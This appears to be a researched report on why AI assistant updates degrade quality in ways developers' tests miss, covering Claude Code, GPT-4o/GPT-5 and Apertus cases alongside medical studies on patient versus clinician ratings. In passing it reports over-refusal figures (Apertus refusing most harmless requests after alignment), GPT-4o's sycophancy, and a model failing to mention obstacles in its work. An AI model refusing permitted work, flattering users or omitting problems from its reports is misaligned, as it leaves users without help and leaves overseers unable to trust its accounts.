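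Anthropic concluded that it needed more sensitive evaluations, run continuously on the systems customers use, and better tools for following up complaints. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes the programmer Mike Hearn, who was struck instead by the apparent absence of unit tests, which check one component of a program at a time. This is a fair objection to the handling of the compiler bug, which a unit test might have found with less effort than any test of the whole model, but a unit test wouldn't have measured how much users were suffering.

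### Claude Code, March and April 2026

About six months later, Claude Code users complained again. The three changes behind those complaints reached the public in quite different ways, and in one case the tests had worked.

Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium after hearing from users that the model sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. In its internal tests, medium effort gave slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits on most tasks. The company judged this trade-off worthwhile and explained why in a message inside the product. Many users disagreed, telling Anthropic that they would rather have the more intelligent setting by default and choose less effort for simple tasks themselves. The company first tried making the setting easier to find, then reversed the decision after 34 days.

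A more accurate test would not have prevented this, because Anthropic knew the direction and rough size of the loss but misjudged how much users would mind. Usage figures would not have settled how much they minded either. Most users kept the medium setting even after Anthropic made the alternative more visible, which could mean that they were content or that they never change defaults. OpenAI made a similar trade-off in January 2026, when it shortened a ChatGPT model's thinking time after finding that users preferred faster answers. It also shortened the "Extended" setting by mistake, and restored it 25 days later.

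The bug that discarded Claude's earlier reasoning, by contrast, was unintentional. Anthropic had meant to clear old reasoning only once, when someone returned to a session after more than an hour, to make resuming it cheaper. Besides Claude's forgetfulness, users noticed that they were reaching their usage limits sooner, which Anthropic believes the bug also caused.

The faulty code had passed human and automated review, several layers of automated testing, and everyday use by Anthropic's own staff. A test that starts a fresh session and finishes within the hour could not trigger the bug. Two unrelated experiments also hid it. One suppressed it in most command-line sessions, so engineers missed it even when they tried the public version. They took more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and the bug lasted 15 days. Anthropic later had its newer model, Opus 4.7, review the faulty code.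 Given enough of the surrounding code, Opus 4.7 found the bug, which the older Opus 4.6 did not.

Anthropic's first set of tests was too narrow to catch the problem with the length limit. The company had told the model to keep its text between actions to 25 words and its final answers to 100, unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing showed no regressions. After users complained, Anthropic removed lines of the system prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed the 3 per cent drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic could have run that evaluation earlier, but had no particular reason to do so before the complaints.

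At least one of the three changes was in force on all but about six days between 4 March and 20 April. Anthropic began investigating in early March but at first couldn't distinguish the reports from normal variation in user feedback. Besides the wider testing of system prompts, it decided to have more of its staff use exactly the version that customers have, and to add a waiting period before changes that might reduce intelligence reach everyone. It credited the discovery of the faults to users who had sent feedback or posted examples that engineers could reproduce.

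### The removal of GPT-4o, August 2025 and February 2026

The GPT-5 case is harder to judge, because some of what users missed was close to what OpenAI had been trying to remove. In August 2025 the company made GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT and withdrew GPT-4o from most users. OpenAI's own tests showed a clear improvement. Sycophancy fell, factual claims by the main GPT-5 chat model were wrong 26 per cent less often than GPT-4o's, and 44 per cent fewer answers contained a major factual error. GPT-5 did worse on some tests, including a statistically significant decline on threatening hate speech. Outside experts also considered GPT-5 safer. Nina Vasan, who directs a Stanford laboratory that compared the two models, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that GPT-5 was better at detecting mental health problems.

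Within hours, thousands of people were protesting. In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) studied 1,482 English-language posts on X with the hashtag #Keep4o, all made between 6 and 14 August. Two researchers read every post and marked which of ten themes it contained. About 27 per cent expressed attachment to the model as a companion, about 13 per cent described depending on it for work or other practical purposes, and about 6 per cent did both.

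The complaints about work are easier to interpret as losses of usefulness than the posts about attachment. Users had learned GPT-4o's quirks and built their routines around them. One user described the model as a partner in a creative business and its sudden removal as a huge blow. Others found GPT-5 less creative, or unreliable for complex professional tasks. The posts about attachment used the language of friendship and bereavement, and it is difficult to decide how much weight an evaluator should give them.

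Lai also found a third grievance, the lack of choice. Among posts that mentioned losing the choice of model, 27.7 per cent also made demands in terms of rights or consent, compared with 14.9 per cent of the rest. Among the posts with the most coercive language, such as "forced" or "imposed", the figure was 51.6 per cent, but there were only 31 of them. These are associations between words in posts, so they don't prove that giving people a choice would have prevented the protest. But they suggest that part of the loss came from how OpenAI made the change and had little to do with the quality of GPT-5's answers, so comparing answers could not have measured it.

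The sample has serious limits, most of which Lai acknowledges. The posts came from only 381 accounts, an average of nearly four each, and some were automated. Everyone in the sample used a protest hashtag, so satisfied users were unlikely to appear. People also write for effect on social media. And 59 per cent of the posts matched none of the ten themes. The 27 per cent is therefore a share of protest posts and cannot be converted into a share of ChatGPT's users. The study is much more useful for identifying what people said they had lost than for estimating how many had lost it.

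OpenAI restored GPT-4o as an option for paying users within days. BGR's *ChatGPT Plus Users Get Access To More Legacy Models* (2025) reported that by 13 August the company had brought back more of the older models and was working on a warmer personality for GPT-5. OpenAI evidently took the complaint seriously as a business matter too. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT told all employees in October that the safer model wasn't connecting with users. A memo linked to that message set a goal of increasing daily users by 5 per cent by the end of the year.

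OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT for good on 13 February 2026, with about two weeks' notice. OpenAI (2026) said it had restored the model earlier because some paying users needed more time to move work such as creative brainstorming and preferred its warmth and conversational style. The company said it had since used their feedback to improve the personality and creative abilities of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and had added controls for warmth and enthusiasm. It also said that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose GPT-4o each day, and that retiring it would let the company focus on the models most people use.

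These are reasonable grounds, but the 0.1 per cent is weaker evidence than it looks. OpenAI had brought the model back for paying users, so most of the people in that total may never have had the option. Those who did had to pick the old model over the default, and the Claude Code episode shows how few people change a default. Even 0.1 per cent can be a lot of people. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users in late 2025, and 0.1 per cent of that is 800,000, although fewer people use it on any given day. The figure shows that only a small share of users were still choosing GPT-4o, but not whether the rest had found a satisfactory replacement.

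It's also uncertain whether OpenAI's tests missed the loss of warmth, since the company may have measured it privately. The best hint that they did miss it is in OpenAI's March 2026 release notes, which describe tone, relevance and conversational flow as "nuanced problems that don't always show up in benchmarks".

### Apertus and the long conversation

Two Swiss universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus 1.0 in September 2025. It was a first release, so users had no earlier version to compare it with. It belongs here because its developers have documented how a complaint became a test.

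Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) report in *From Open Text Models to Open Multimodal Reasoners* that complaints about version 1.0 concentrated on a failure the project's benchmarks had not measured. The model's output would degenerate in long conversations, particularly when people switched between languages. People are likely to switch quite often in a country with four national languages, but a benchmark of single questions in a single language would never include switching.

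For version 1.5, released in 2026, the team began measuring the repetition users had complained about by calculating how much of the model's output consists of repeated n-grams, which are runs of a fixed number of consecutive words or word fragments. If a passage contains 100 runs of four words and only 40 of them are different, 60 per cent are repeats, and the model is probably stuck in a loop. The developers also compare how the model responds to the same prompts after every post-training stage, so they can find the stage where a problem began.

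The new metric is objective and easy to compute, but it doesn't quite measure what users complained about. The team calculates it on answers to a small set of existing benchmarks, not on long conversations in mixed languages. A model could stop repeating itself on those benchmarks and still fail in the fortieth message of a conversation that moves from German to French. Something similar could happen with almost any complaint that a developer turns into a metric, and the surest check is to ask the people who complained.

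Xu and colleagues did measure and publish another loss that users might mind. On a set of difficult but mostly harmless requests, the smaller model refused 3.6 per cent after supervised fine-tuning and 81.5 per cent after the final alignment stages. For the larger model, refusals rose from 2.9 to 67.6 per cent. A model could reasonably refuse some of these requests, so the developers treat the figures as a trend rather than a rate of mistakes. Even so, the increase is very large, and they released the models with it.

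### Sorting the causes

These episodes have four main causes, and the April 2025 update appears twice because two things went wrong.

| Why testing didn't prevent the loss | Episodes | What might have helped |
|---|---|---|
| Not measured | GPT-4o's sycophancy; Claude Code's length limit, in the first set of tests; degeneration in Apertus 1.0; probably the warmth and style that users missed in GPT-5 | A test of that quality, on the kind of task where people notice it |
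| Measured but outweighed | Claude Code's lower reasoning effort | Asking users beforehand which they would rather have |
| Not reproducible | Claude's three infrastructure bugs; Claude Code's discarded reasoning | Testing the product exactly as customers get it, and collecting reports with a time and an example |
| Contradicted by a favourable A/B test | GPT-4o's sycophantic update | An agreed rule for what happens when users' ratings and testers' judgement conflict |

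Some of these cases could fit in more than one row. The routing bug in Claude might have been easy to reproduce if Anthropic had been running its evaluations continuously on its production systems, in which case it belongs partly in the first row. GPT-5 belongs in the second row if OpenAI knew from private measurements that the model would seem colder and accepted that in exchange for less sycophancy.

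These episodes can't be used to estimate a failure rate. They are public because many people complained and the developer then published an explanation. The list leaves out losses that users didn't notice or blamed on their own prompts. It also leaves out false alarms, since a company has little reason to write a postmortem about unfounded complaints.

Losses that developers caught themselves are missing too. In June 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its o4-mini model less than a week after releasing it, because automated monitoring had detected an increase in content flags. When Xu and colleagues were training the smaller Apertus 1.5 model, its score on a test of finding and combining information in very long texts fell from 61.5 to 18.9 after supervised fine-tuning. They added a training stage that brought the score back to 59.5, so users of the finished model never encountered the problem.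 To estimate how often updates make an assistant worse, someone would have to measure every update over a period in the same way, including those that nobody complained about.

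## What medicine found when patients and clinicians rated the same treatment

Medical researchers have often compared patients' and clinicians' ratings of the same treatment. Their results give some idea of what an AI developer's judgement might miss and how far to trust users' own reports.

### Side effects

PANTHER was a randomised trial of two chemotherapy schedules for early breast cancer at 86 sites in Sweden, Germany and Austria. *Concordance between clinician-reported toxicities and patient-reported symptom severity* (Filis, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used the trial's records to compare clinicians' and patients' ratings of side effects for 1,566 patients. Before each cycle of chemotherapy, a clinician graded the side effects of the previous one from 0 (none) to 4 (life-threatening). Midway through treatment and at the end, patients answered questions about the past week on a four-point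 scale from "not at all" to "very much". The study compared six symptoms that both groups had rated, matching grade 1 to "a little", grade 2 to "quite a bit", and so on.

They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 when two raters always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than they would by chance. For example, midway through the more intensive schedule, clinician and patient agreed in 69 per cent of 653 cases on whether the patient had any fatigue. But patients reported fatigue 83 per cent of the time and clinicians 74 per cent, so two people answering at random at those rates would have agreed 66 per cent of the time. Kappa is the gain over chance divided by the largest possible gain, which here is (69 − 66)/(100 − 66), or about 0.09.

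On the full four-level scale, with partial credit for near misses, kappa ran from 0.04 to 0.37 in the detailed results. (The abstract gives a slightly narrower range, 0.07 to 0.34.)

| Symptom | What the questionnaire asked patients about | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Diarrhoea | Having diarrhoea | 0.23 to 0.37 |
| Nausea | Feeling nauseated | 0.26 to 0.35 |
| Vomiting | Having vomited | 0.26 to 0.34 |
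| Pain | Having pain, and pain getting in the way of daily activities | 0.07 to 0.25 |
| Fatigue | Needing rest, feeling weak, being tired | 0.14 to 0.21 |
| Mucositis (inflammation of the mouth) | Having a dry mouth | 0.04 to 0.14 |

When patient and clinician disagreed, the clinician usually gave the lower grade. This happened in 36 to 54 per cent of cases for fatigue and 23 to 38 per cent for pain, depending on the schedule and the stage of treatment, but in only 5 to 11 per cent for vomiting. Filis and colleagues report that clinicians graded higher than patients in under 5 per cent of observations, but their own yes-or-no table has higher figures for some symptoms. Midway through the intensive schedule, for example, in 11 per cent of cases clinicians recorded nausea that the patient had not reported.

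Some of the disagreement comes from the comparison itself. Agreement was lowest for mucositis, but that comparison paired a dry mouth with an inflamed one, which are different complaints. Clinicians also graded a whole cycle of two or three weeks, while patients described only the last week, which could explain the nausea that only clinicians recorded. And a doctor's "moderate" may not equal a patient's "quite a bit". The yes-or-no comparison avoids that last problem, but agreement there was just as poor, with kappa between 0.03 and 0.35.

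Patients and clinicians agreed more about symptoms that can be seen or counted. A patient can tell the doctor how many times she vomited, but tiredness can't be counted and often has no outward sign. Nausea was an exception: it is a feeling too, but agreement was as good for nausea as for vomiting. Clinicians may ask about it more because it is a well-known effect of chemotherapy.

A smaller French study, *Patient Versus Clinician Reported Symptoms Agreement in Advanced Metastatic Bladder Cancer Patients* (Annakib, Di Méglio and colleagues, 2025), found wider gaps. It followed 39 people taking the immunotherapy drug pembrolizumab. Patients and clinicians rated the same 20 symptoms without seeing each other's answers. Patients reported fatigue on 53.3 per cent of questionnaires. Clinicians reported it on 23.4 per cent according to the abstract, but 29.4 per cent according to a table in the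 article. Patients reported severe fatigue on 23.4 per cent of questionnaires and clinicians on 2.6 per cent. Agreement on severe symptoms, measured by kappa, was never higher than 0.161.

The researchers counted a symptom as absent whenever a clinician left it blank on a completed form, which probably widened the gaps between patients' and clinicians' reports. This may also explain the largest gap, which was for pain and swelling at the injection site. Patients reported it 65.8 per cent of the time and clinicians 0.4 per cent. Doctors could have seen the swelling, but they may not have looked for it or written it down.

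The most reassuring figures come from routine care at a hospital near Paris. *Concordance between patient-reported outcomes and CTCAE clinician-reported toxicities during outpatient chemotherapy courses* (Huynh-Dagher, Duong and colleagues, 2025) compared doctors' grades of side effects with 519 online questionnaires in a study of 122 patients. Of 2,076 paired ratings of single symptoms, only 27 (1.3 per cent) differed on whether the symptom was severe.

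That percentage is low mainly because severe symptoms were rare. Of the 28 severe symptoms recorded, patients reported 17 and doctors reported 12, with only one reported by both. Doctors graded symptoms at the session, while patients answered at home a couple of days before or after it, so some of these pairs may describe different days. The study also left out pain and fatigue, where disagreement is usually greatest.

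Doctors in this study sometimes rated symptoms as more severe than patients did. For peripheral neuropathy, nerve damage that causes numbness or tingling, doctors gave a moderate grade in 52 of 360 cases, and in 44 of those the patient had given a lower one. Patients gave a moderate grade 18 times. A doctor who knows that a drug damages nerves may take slight numbness more seriously than a patient who has got used to it. In general, however, doctors under-report symptoms. *Developing tumor-specific PRO-CTCAE item sets* (Günther, Hentschel and colleagues, 2023) cites an analysis of three cancer trials in which physicians under-reported 41 to 74 per cent of symptoms and 13 to 50 per cent of severe ones.

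### Benefits

Researchers have tended to treat clinicians' ratings of psychotherapy as more objective than patients' own questionnaires, which they thought likely to overstate the benefits. They expected this because someone who has spent three months in therapy knows they were treated, has put effort into it and probably hopes that it worked.

*Self-reports vs clinician ratings of efficacies of psychotherapies for depression* (Miguel, Harrer and colleagues, 2025) compared patients' and clinicians' ratings in 91 randomised trials with 7,250 participants. Every trial had used both kinds of rating after treatment, so the two ratings covered the same therapy in the same people. Patients who had therapy ended up less depressed than those in the control groups, by 0.87 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's scores are spread) on clinicians' ratings and 0.75 on patients' own.

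Patients reported 0.12 less benefit than clinicians did (95 per cent confidence interval 0.03 to 0.21). That is half of 0.24, which Miguel and colleagues use as a rough threshold for clinical importance. When the clinicians didn't know who had received therapy, the gap was 0.10. In the 17 trials where they knew, or where this wasn't reported, the gap was 0.20, but it could be zero because the interval is −0.03 to 0.43.

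Trials with general adult samples showed no gap. The gap came from trials with particular groups, such as older people and women with depression around childbirth, where it was 0.20. These trials often used questionnaires written for the group in question, so the gap may be due to the questionnaires rather than to who filled them in. When the researchers kept only trials that used the two most common scales, one for patients and one for clinicians, the gap shrank to 0.04. They rated the certainty of the main result as low.

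The study undermines the assumption that patients' ratings must be inflated because patients know what treatment they had. It does not establish that clinicians exaggerate. Miguel and colleagues point out that clinicians may notice real changes in behaviour or facial expression before patients do, or that depressed people may be pessimistic about their own progress.

Even a clinician who doesn't know which group a patient is in bases the rating largely on what the patient says in an interview. If hope leads patients to overstate their progress, it could raise both the patients' and the clinicians' ratings, and comparing them wouldn't reveal the overstatement.

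Similar averages can also hide a lot of disagreement about individuals. Miguel and colleagues cite a study of routine hospital treatment for depression in which clinicians' and patients' ratings agreed little on who had failed to improve, and not at all on who had got worse. For measuring losses, this disagreement is more worrying than the 0.12 difference in average benefit.

### Judges with a stake in the result

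The best way to find out whether knowing the treatment sways an assessor is to have two people assess the same patients, one who knows the treatment (unblinded) and one who doesn't (blinded). Hróbjartsson and colleagues collected trials that had done this. Page, Higgins and colleagues (2016) include their results in *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials*, a review of 24 studies of bias in trials. For subjective yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether a patient had improved, unblinded assessors' odds ratios were on average 36 per cent more favourable to the treatment. If a blinded assessor found that a treatment multiplied the odds of a bad outcome by 0.80, an unblinded one would typically have put the figure at about 0.51.

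*Blinding in Clinical Trials* (Monaghan, Agudelo and colleagues, 2021) reports the same research group's figures for other kinds of outcome. Unblinded assessors exaggerated effects by 27 per cent when they judged how soon something happened and by 68 per cent when they scored patients on a scale. Many articles on blinding cite such figures, but they come from the same few reviews, so the repetition doesn't make them more certain.

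More recent evidence suggests a smaller effect. Pitre, Kirsh and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of blinding on trial results*, reviewed 47 studies and found that when blinded and unblinded assessors judged the same yes-or-no outcomes, the unblinded assessors exaggerated the treatment effect by about 14 per cent. They consider this finding moderately certain. They also note that MetaBLIND, a large study published in 2020, found no evidence of a difference between blinded and unblinded trials, though its estimates were too imprecise to rule one out.

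The effect of unblinded assessors seems to depend on the type of outcome. It disappeared when Page and colleagues pooled studies that mixed objective and subjective outcomes. This makes sense, since an assessor's hopes can influence a judgement about mobility much more easily than a count of deaths.

Patients also have a stake in the result, and the evidence of bias in their ratings is about as strong as it is for assessors. In trials that randomised people to blinded and unblinded versions of the same comparison, unblinded patients exaggerated the benefit by 0.56 standard deviations. Many of those trials tested acupuncture, where the bias was largest. Page and colleagues combined this result with a second study, of osteoarthritis trials, and got 0.37, with an interval that just includes zero. Pitre and colleagues found, with low certainty, that odds ratios were about 15 per cent more favourable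 in trials with unblinded patients, almost the same as their figure for assessors. Blinding only the professionals would therefore leave much of the bias in place.

Psychotherapy researchers have studied a stronger kind of stake, which they call allegiance: a researcher's belief that a particular therapy, often one they invented, is superior. *A systematic appraisal of allegiance effect in randomized controlled trials of psychotherapy* (Dragioti, Dimoliatis and colleagues, 2015) compared trials with and without an allegiant author in 30 meta-analyses covering 240 trials.

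| Trials compared with those that had no allegiant author | Odds ratio in favour of the therapy |
|---|---|
| Any sign of allegiance | 1.31 times as high |
| An author had developed the therapy | 1.36 times as high |
| An author had developed it and also trained or supervised the therapists | 2.39 times as high |

The last figure rests on only six meta-analyses and could plausibly be anywhere from 1.15 to 4.99. In 12 of the 30 meta-analyses, the trials without allegiance had better results. Dragioti and colleagues found no significant effect of allegiance for cognitive behavioural therapy, the most studied kind.

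Allegiance can affect results even without biased judging. An inventor may train therapists better than anyone else can, so the therapy really does work better in the inventor's trials. An inventor may also be slower to publish a disappointing trial. Dragioti and colleagues found no allegiance effect in trials that checked whether therapists had delivered the treatment as intended, and a ratio of 1.54 in trials that hadn't. Both estimates have wide uncertainty, but they suggest that independent checking of the work may help even when the inventor stays involved.

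### What a rating scale counts as illness

Even a blinded, honest rater can produce a slanted result if the scale favours one treatment. The Hamilton Depression Rating Scale, which dates from 1960, is a standard measure in antidepressant trials. A clinician interviews the patient and scores 17 items, including mood, guilt, anxiety, appetite, weight and sexual interest. Three of the items cover insomnia (trouble falling asleep, waking in the night and waking too early). Each is worth up to two points, so sleep accounts for six of the roughly 50 points available.

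Six points is a lot compared with the effects measured in trials. *SSRIs*, a review of the controversies over that class of antidepressants, cites an analysis by Kirsch and colleagues in which the average difference between drug and placebo was 1.80 points. A drug that made people sleepy could produce a difference of that size by lowering each of the three insomnia items by 0.6 points, without improving anyone's mood.

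Hieronymus, Lisinski and colleagues (2021), in *Do side effects of antidepressants impact efficacy estimates*, mention this possibility for sedating drugs, but they tested the opposite one, that side effects raise depression scores. SSRIs and related drugs can cause insomnia, nausea and loss of sexual interest, all of which a Hamilton rater may count as depression. They pooled 13 trials of duloxetine, a drug related to SSRIs, and looked at patients who completed a trial on duloxetine or an SSRI. More severe side effects went with higher depression scores on the full scale. Of the patients with none of these side effects, 44 per cent reached remission, compared with 34 per cent of those with the most severe ones.

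The link disappeared when the researchers used a six-item version of the scale that focuses on core symptoms such as mood and guilt and leaves out sleep and sex. A weaker link reappeared when they included patients who had dropped out. Some of the overlap may also come from doctors recording symptoms of depression as side effects. Still, the full scale could make an antidepressant that causes sleepiness look better than it is, and one that keeps people awake look worse.

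A scale that favors sedating drugs can stay in use even if nobody designed it to favor them, because the companies that sell those drugs have no reason to object. Researchers who make up their own scales have even more freedom over what to measure. *Why clinical trial outcomes fail to translate into benefits for patients* describes a review of 300 schizophrenia trials, which were more likely to have positive results when they used unpublished, unvalidated scales.

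The Hamilton scale is also used to define success, and researchers generally count a patient as being in remission at a score of 7 or less. To find out whether patients would define remission that way, the psychiatrist Mark Zimmerman and colleagues gave a short questionnaire to 535 outpatients being treated for major depression (*How should remission from depression be defined?*, 2006). According to *Assessment of minimum clinically important difference in symptoms and functionality*, a later paper on Japanese patients, the outpatients in Zimmerman's study put positive mental health first, meaning optimism, vigour and self-confidence. Next came feeling like their usual selves, functioning normally at work or home, feeling in control of their emotions, and enjoying relationships. The absence of symptoms of depression, which is all that a low Hamilton score shows, came sixth.

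The same patient can meet one definition and not the other. Zimmerman, Martinez and colleagues (2012), in *Why Do Some Depressed Outpatients Who Are in Remission*, studied patients who were in remission according to their Hamilton scores but did not consider themselves to be in remission. Such a patient may have stopped crying and started sleeping but still not feel like the person she was before.

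In *Patients' and clinicians' perspectives on relevant treatment outcomes in depression*, a small interview study with 11 patients and seven clinicians, both groups wanted patients to regain their social lives and quality of life and to achieve personal goals. All the clinicians also stressed reducing symptoms, which wasn't an obvious theme among the patients. This suggests that the scale leaves out outcomes that the people who use it value, and changing who does the rating wouldn't fix that unless the scale changed too.

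A broader definition of remission isn't better for every purpose. *Broader conceptualization of remission assessed by the remission from depression questionnaire* reports on 613 patients who were in remission by the Hamilton scale. Their scores on a questionnaire that Zimmerman's group had built from patients' priorities did not predict who would still be in remission six months later, who would relapse, or what quality of life they would have. Feeling like oneself again may matter a great deal to patients even if it doesn't predict anything else. An evaluator who adds such a measure should be clear about whether the reason is that patients value what it measures or that it is expected to predict later outcomes.

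### Putting patients' reports to use

All these studies concern who is right about the patient's condition. Ethan Basch and colleagues asked whether patients would do better if someone acted on their reports. Basch, Charlot and Dueck write in *Population‐level evidence of survival benefits of patient‐reported outcome symptom monitoring software systems* (2020) that care teams miss up to half of patients' symptoms, so there was much to improve.

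Basch's trial at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York involved 766 people having chemotherapy for advanced solid tumours. Some received usual care, while the others got a weekly email asking them to report on 12 common side effects through a website. The system alerted a nurse if a patient reported a severe symptom or a marked change, and doctors received summaries at appointments. *Remote Oncology Care*, a review of the technology, gives the results.

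| Outcome | Weekly reporting | Usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of life improved | 34% | 18% |
| Visited the emergency department | 34% | 41% |
| Median survival | 31.2 months | 26.0 months |

Five extra months of life would be an impressive result for a new drug, and even more so for a questionnaire, but the trial took place at a single hospital and the survival result was only just statistically significant. Günther and colleagues mention criticism of the trial's methods but also note that a further trial confirmed its findings. In *The Effects of Patient-Reported Outcome Screening on the Survival of People*, Caminiti, Maglietta and colleagues (2022) combined six studies and cautiously concluded that such monitoring could lengthen survival.

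The largest follow-up, the PRO-TECT trial, was less encouraging on that point. *Identification of meaningful individual-level change thresholds for worsening* describes its design, in which patients at 26 of 52 community cancer practices across the United States reported their symptoms weekly from home. The final results, published in 2025, showed no difference in overall survival, although patients who reported their symptoms went longer before their first emergency visit. The benefit to patients' daily lives therefore looks fairly solid, but the gain in survival does not.

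These trials tested a whole system, including the alerts and the nurses who responded to them, so they can't show that collecting reports helps if nobody reads them.

### What carries over to AI

The medical evidence supports having both patients and clinicians rate a treatment. In the Paris study, either group alone would have missed a large share of the severe symptoms. The same is likely true of developers and users rating an AI update. OpenAI found in its own tests that GPT-6.2 was failing to mention obstacles in its work, while users quickly noticed that GPT-5 was cold. If the pattern in cancer care holds, a developer will be best at detecting failures that are visible in the conversation, such as a wrong date or a program that crashes. It will be worse at detecting the equivalents of fatigue, such as the effort of checking every answer or the feeling that one's writing has started to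 sound like everybody else's.

The evidence also supports blinding both raters. Neither the users nor the people who score the answers, whether or not they work for the developer, should know which version produced each answer. The people who protested against the loss of GPT-4o knew what OpenAI had taken away, just as unblinded patients know which treatment they received. Their complaints may be right, but a blinded comparison would be much better evidence of how good the answers were.

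Blinding users of an AI model should be easier than blinding patients in psychotherapy, since a company can offer two versions through the same interface, but it won't work perfectly. Monaghan and colleagues report that blinding may succeed in fewer than half of trials that attempt it, because patients guess their treatment from side effects or compare notes on social media. Users could identify a model by its style just as easily.

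Allegiance is probably the closest parallel. An AI company has invented the treatment, delivers it and usually measures the result, and Dragioti and colleagues' analysis found the largest effects where all three were combined. The parallel is weaker for tests that a computer can mark. The company's hopes for a new model don't affect how a program checks a mathematical answer, just as a count of deaths is hard to bias. With such tests, the company's stake has more influence on its decisions about what to test and which results should stop a release, and blinding can't correct those decisions.

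The numbers from medicine don't transfer to AI development, so the fact that oncologists overlook half of patients' fatigue doesn't mean a developer will overlook half of users' complaints. A clinician can ask a patient about each symptom on an agreed list, whereas a developer mostly sees conversations, ratings and patterns of use, and has no agreed list of what can go wrong. This could make the gap between developers' and users' assessments larger than the gap in medicine. But the developer may have a complete record of the conversation, which could make the gap smaller, since doctors have no such record of a patient's week.

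In Basch's trial, a nurse could respond to a patient's report by phoning that patient and changing their medication. A developer can offer settings for tone or length, but post-training changes the model for everyone, so fixing a problem for one group of users may make the model worse for another.

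## Choosing which losses to measure

An outside evaluator has to decide which possible losses to ask about before writing any questions. If the evaluator leaves out a quality, its loss won't appear in the results, however good the questions are. Rheumatologists left out something important in the 1990s and took more than ten years to correct the omission.

### How fatigue came to count in arthritis trials

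Rheumatoid arthritis is an inflammatory disease that makes joints painful and swollen. In the early 1990s, specialists agreed on seven core outcomes for drug trials, partly through OMERACT, a series of international conferences on measuring outcomes in rheumatology. The seven included tender joints, swollen joints, a blood test for inflammation, pain and disability. As Kirwan and Hewlett recount in *Patient Perspective* (2007), participants at the meetings considered many possible outcomes but never mentioned fatigue, although researchers had been publishing on it since at least 1990. Patients rated some of the core outcomes, such as pain, but they could report only on the outcomes included in the forms.

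In 2002, OMERACT specifically arranged for patients to take part. Eleven patients from seven countries joined a workshop and made clear that well-being, fatigue and disturbed sleep mattered to at least some patients. This led to new research. Researchers in Ireland had earlier asked 58 women with the disease to rate the importance of various symptoms. Fatigue was not on the list, and pain came first. Four years later the researchers added fatigue, and the women put it ahead of pain as the thing they most wanted improved. Their illness may have changed in the meantime, but the first survey could not have shown whether fatigue mattered more to them than pain, because it left fatigue out.

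British researchers ran focus groups in five places, choosing patients who differed in age, sex, length of illness and ability to work. They asked which outcomes mattered, what made patients satisfied or dissatisfied with a treatment, and how they decided whether it was working. Fatigue came up consistently, and patients distinguished it from ordinary tiredness. Researchers then sent the resulting list of outcomes to 323 patients, who ranked fatigue and well-being just below pain and independence but above joint symptoms.

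Measuring a new outcome adds little if the existing measures already capture it. Kirwan, Minnock and colleagues (2007), in a companion *Patient Perspective* paper, checked this in three sets of trial data by trying to predict the change in each measure from the changes in all the others. They counted the variation they couldn't predict as that measure's own contribution. Fatigue accounted for 13 to 27 per cent of the total unpredicted variation, about as much as the established measures. Random error is unpredictable too, so this result alone doesn't prove that fatigue scores are informative. In two tiny studies, patients rated their fatigue twice with no change in treatment. The correlations between the two ratings were 0.85 and 0.65, so the ratings were fairly stable but noisy. An AI evaluator could run the same check by testing whether a developer's published scores already predict users'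 ratings of qualities such as warmth.

In 2006, 89 per cent of voters at OMERACT's final session agreed that studies should measure fatigue whenever possible, in addition to the core set. *What have we learned from a decade of patient involvement in OMERACT* (Kirwan and de Wit, 2011) describes fatigue as part of the core set, so accounts of its formal status differ. It also reports that patients needed information, training and encouragement before they could participate fully. The episode shows that patients changed what researchers measure, but not that anyone's treatment improved as a result.

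### Asking people what the old version did for them

The British focus-group questions need little change for AI. An interviewer can ask what people want from the assistant, what has pleased or annoyed them, and how they decide that an answer is good enough to use. Asking about a recent task helps, because people remember particular tasks better than general impressions. Asking directly what has got worse is riskier, because it invites people to look for faults and misses those who blamed their own prompts for worse answers.

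The best time to interview users is before the update, while they still have the old version and don't yet have a grievance. The evaluator should include people who use the assistant in very different ways, such as programmers, students, people writing in a second language and people who talk to it for company. People who have stopped using the assistant also belong in the sample, because their reasons for leaving won't show up among current users.

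*A simple method to assess and report thematic saturation in qualitative research* (Guest, Namey and Chen, 2020) offers a rule for when to stop interviewing. Suppose the first six interviews produce 40 things that people value. The evaluator then counts how many new ones appear in interviews 7 to 9, then in 8 to 10, and so on. Five new ones would be 12.5 per cent of the original 40, so the interviews should continue. The evaluator can stop once a run of three interviews adds no more than two, or 5 per cent. A stricter version requires a run that adds nothing new.

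New themes can become rare after only a dozen interviews. In a study of 60 interviews that Guest and another team had carried out, the first six contained 70 per cent of the 114 themes and the first 12 contained 92 per cent. But all the participants were sex workers in West Africa. *Characterising and justifying sample size sufficiency in interview-based studies*, a review of such research, notes that more varied samples probably need more interviews, and that one cross-cultural study needed 20 to 40 to find the themes its sites shared. Users of a general assistant have even less in common, so applying the stopping rule separately to each group of users would be safer.

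Interviews are a poor way to find rare losses. Guest and colleagues cite a calculation that a researcher must interview 29 randomly chosen people to have an 80 per cent chance of hearing at least twice about something that 10 per cent of the population would mention. If only 1 per cent would mention it, the chance of hearing about it even once in 29 interviews is about 25 per cent. Public complaints, such as the posts about GPT-4o, can reveal some of the losses that interviews miss.

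### Letting users rank the list

The interviews will probably produce far more outcomes than anyone can measure. *Developing an Outcome Measures in Rheumatology (OMERACT) Core set of Outcome Measures*, a protocol for foot and ankle disorders, describes a way to shorten such a list. Participants rate each outcome from 1 to 9, where 7 or more means it is a priority. They can also suggest missing outcomes. They then see how each group of participants answered and rate everything again.

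The groups may still disagree. In *Refractory inflammatory arthritis definition and model*, a study that used a similar procedure, patients ranked fatigue and disease activity equal first, while rheumatologists ranked joint activity first and stiffness second. Averaging the two rankings would have hidden this disagreement.

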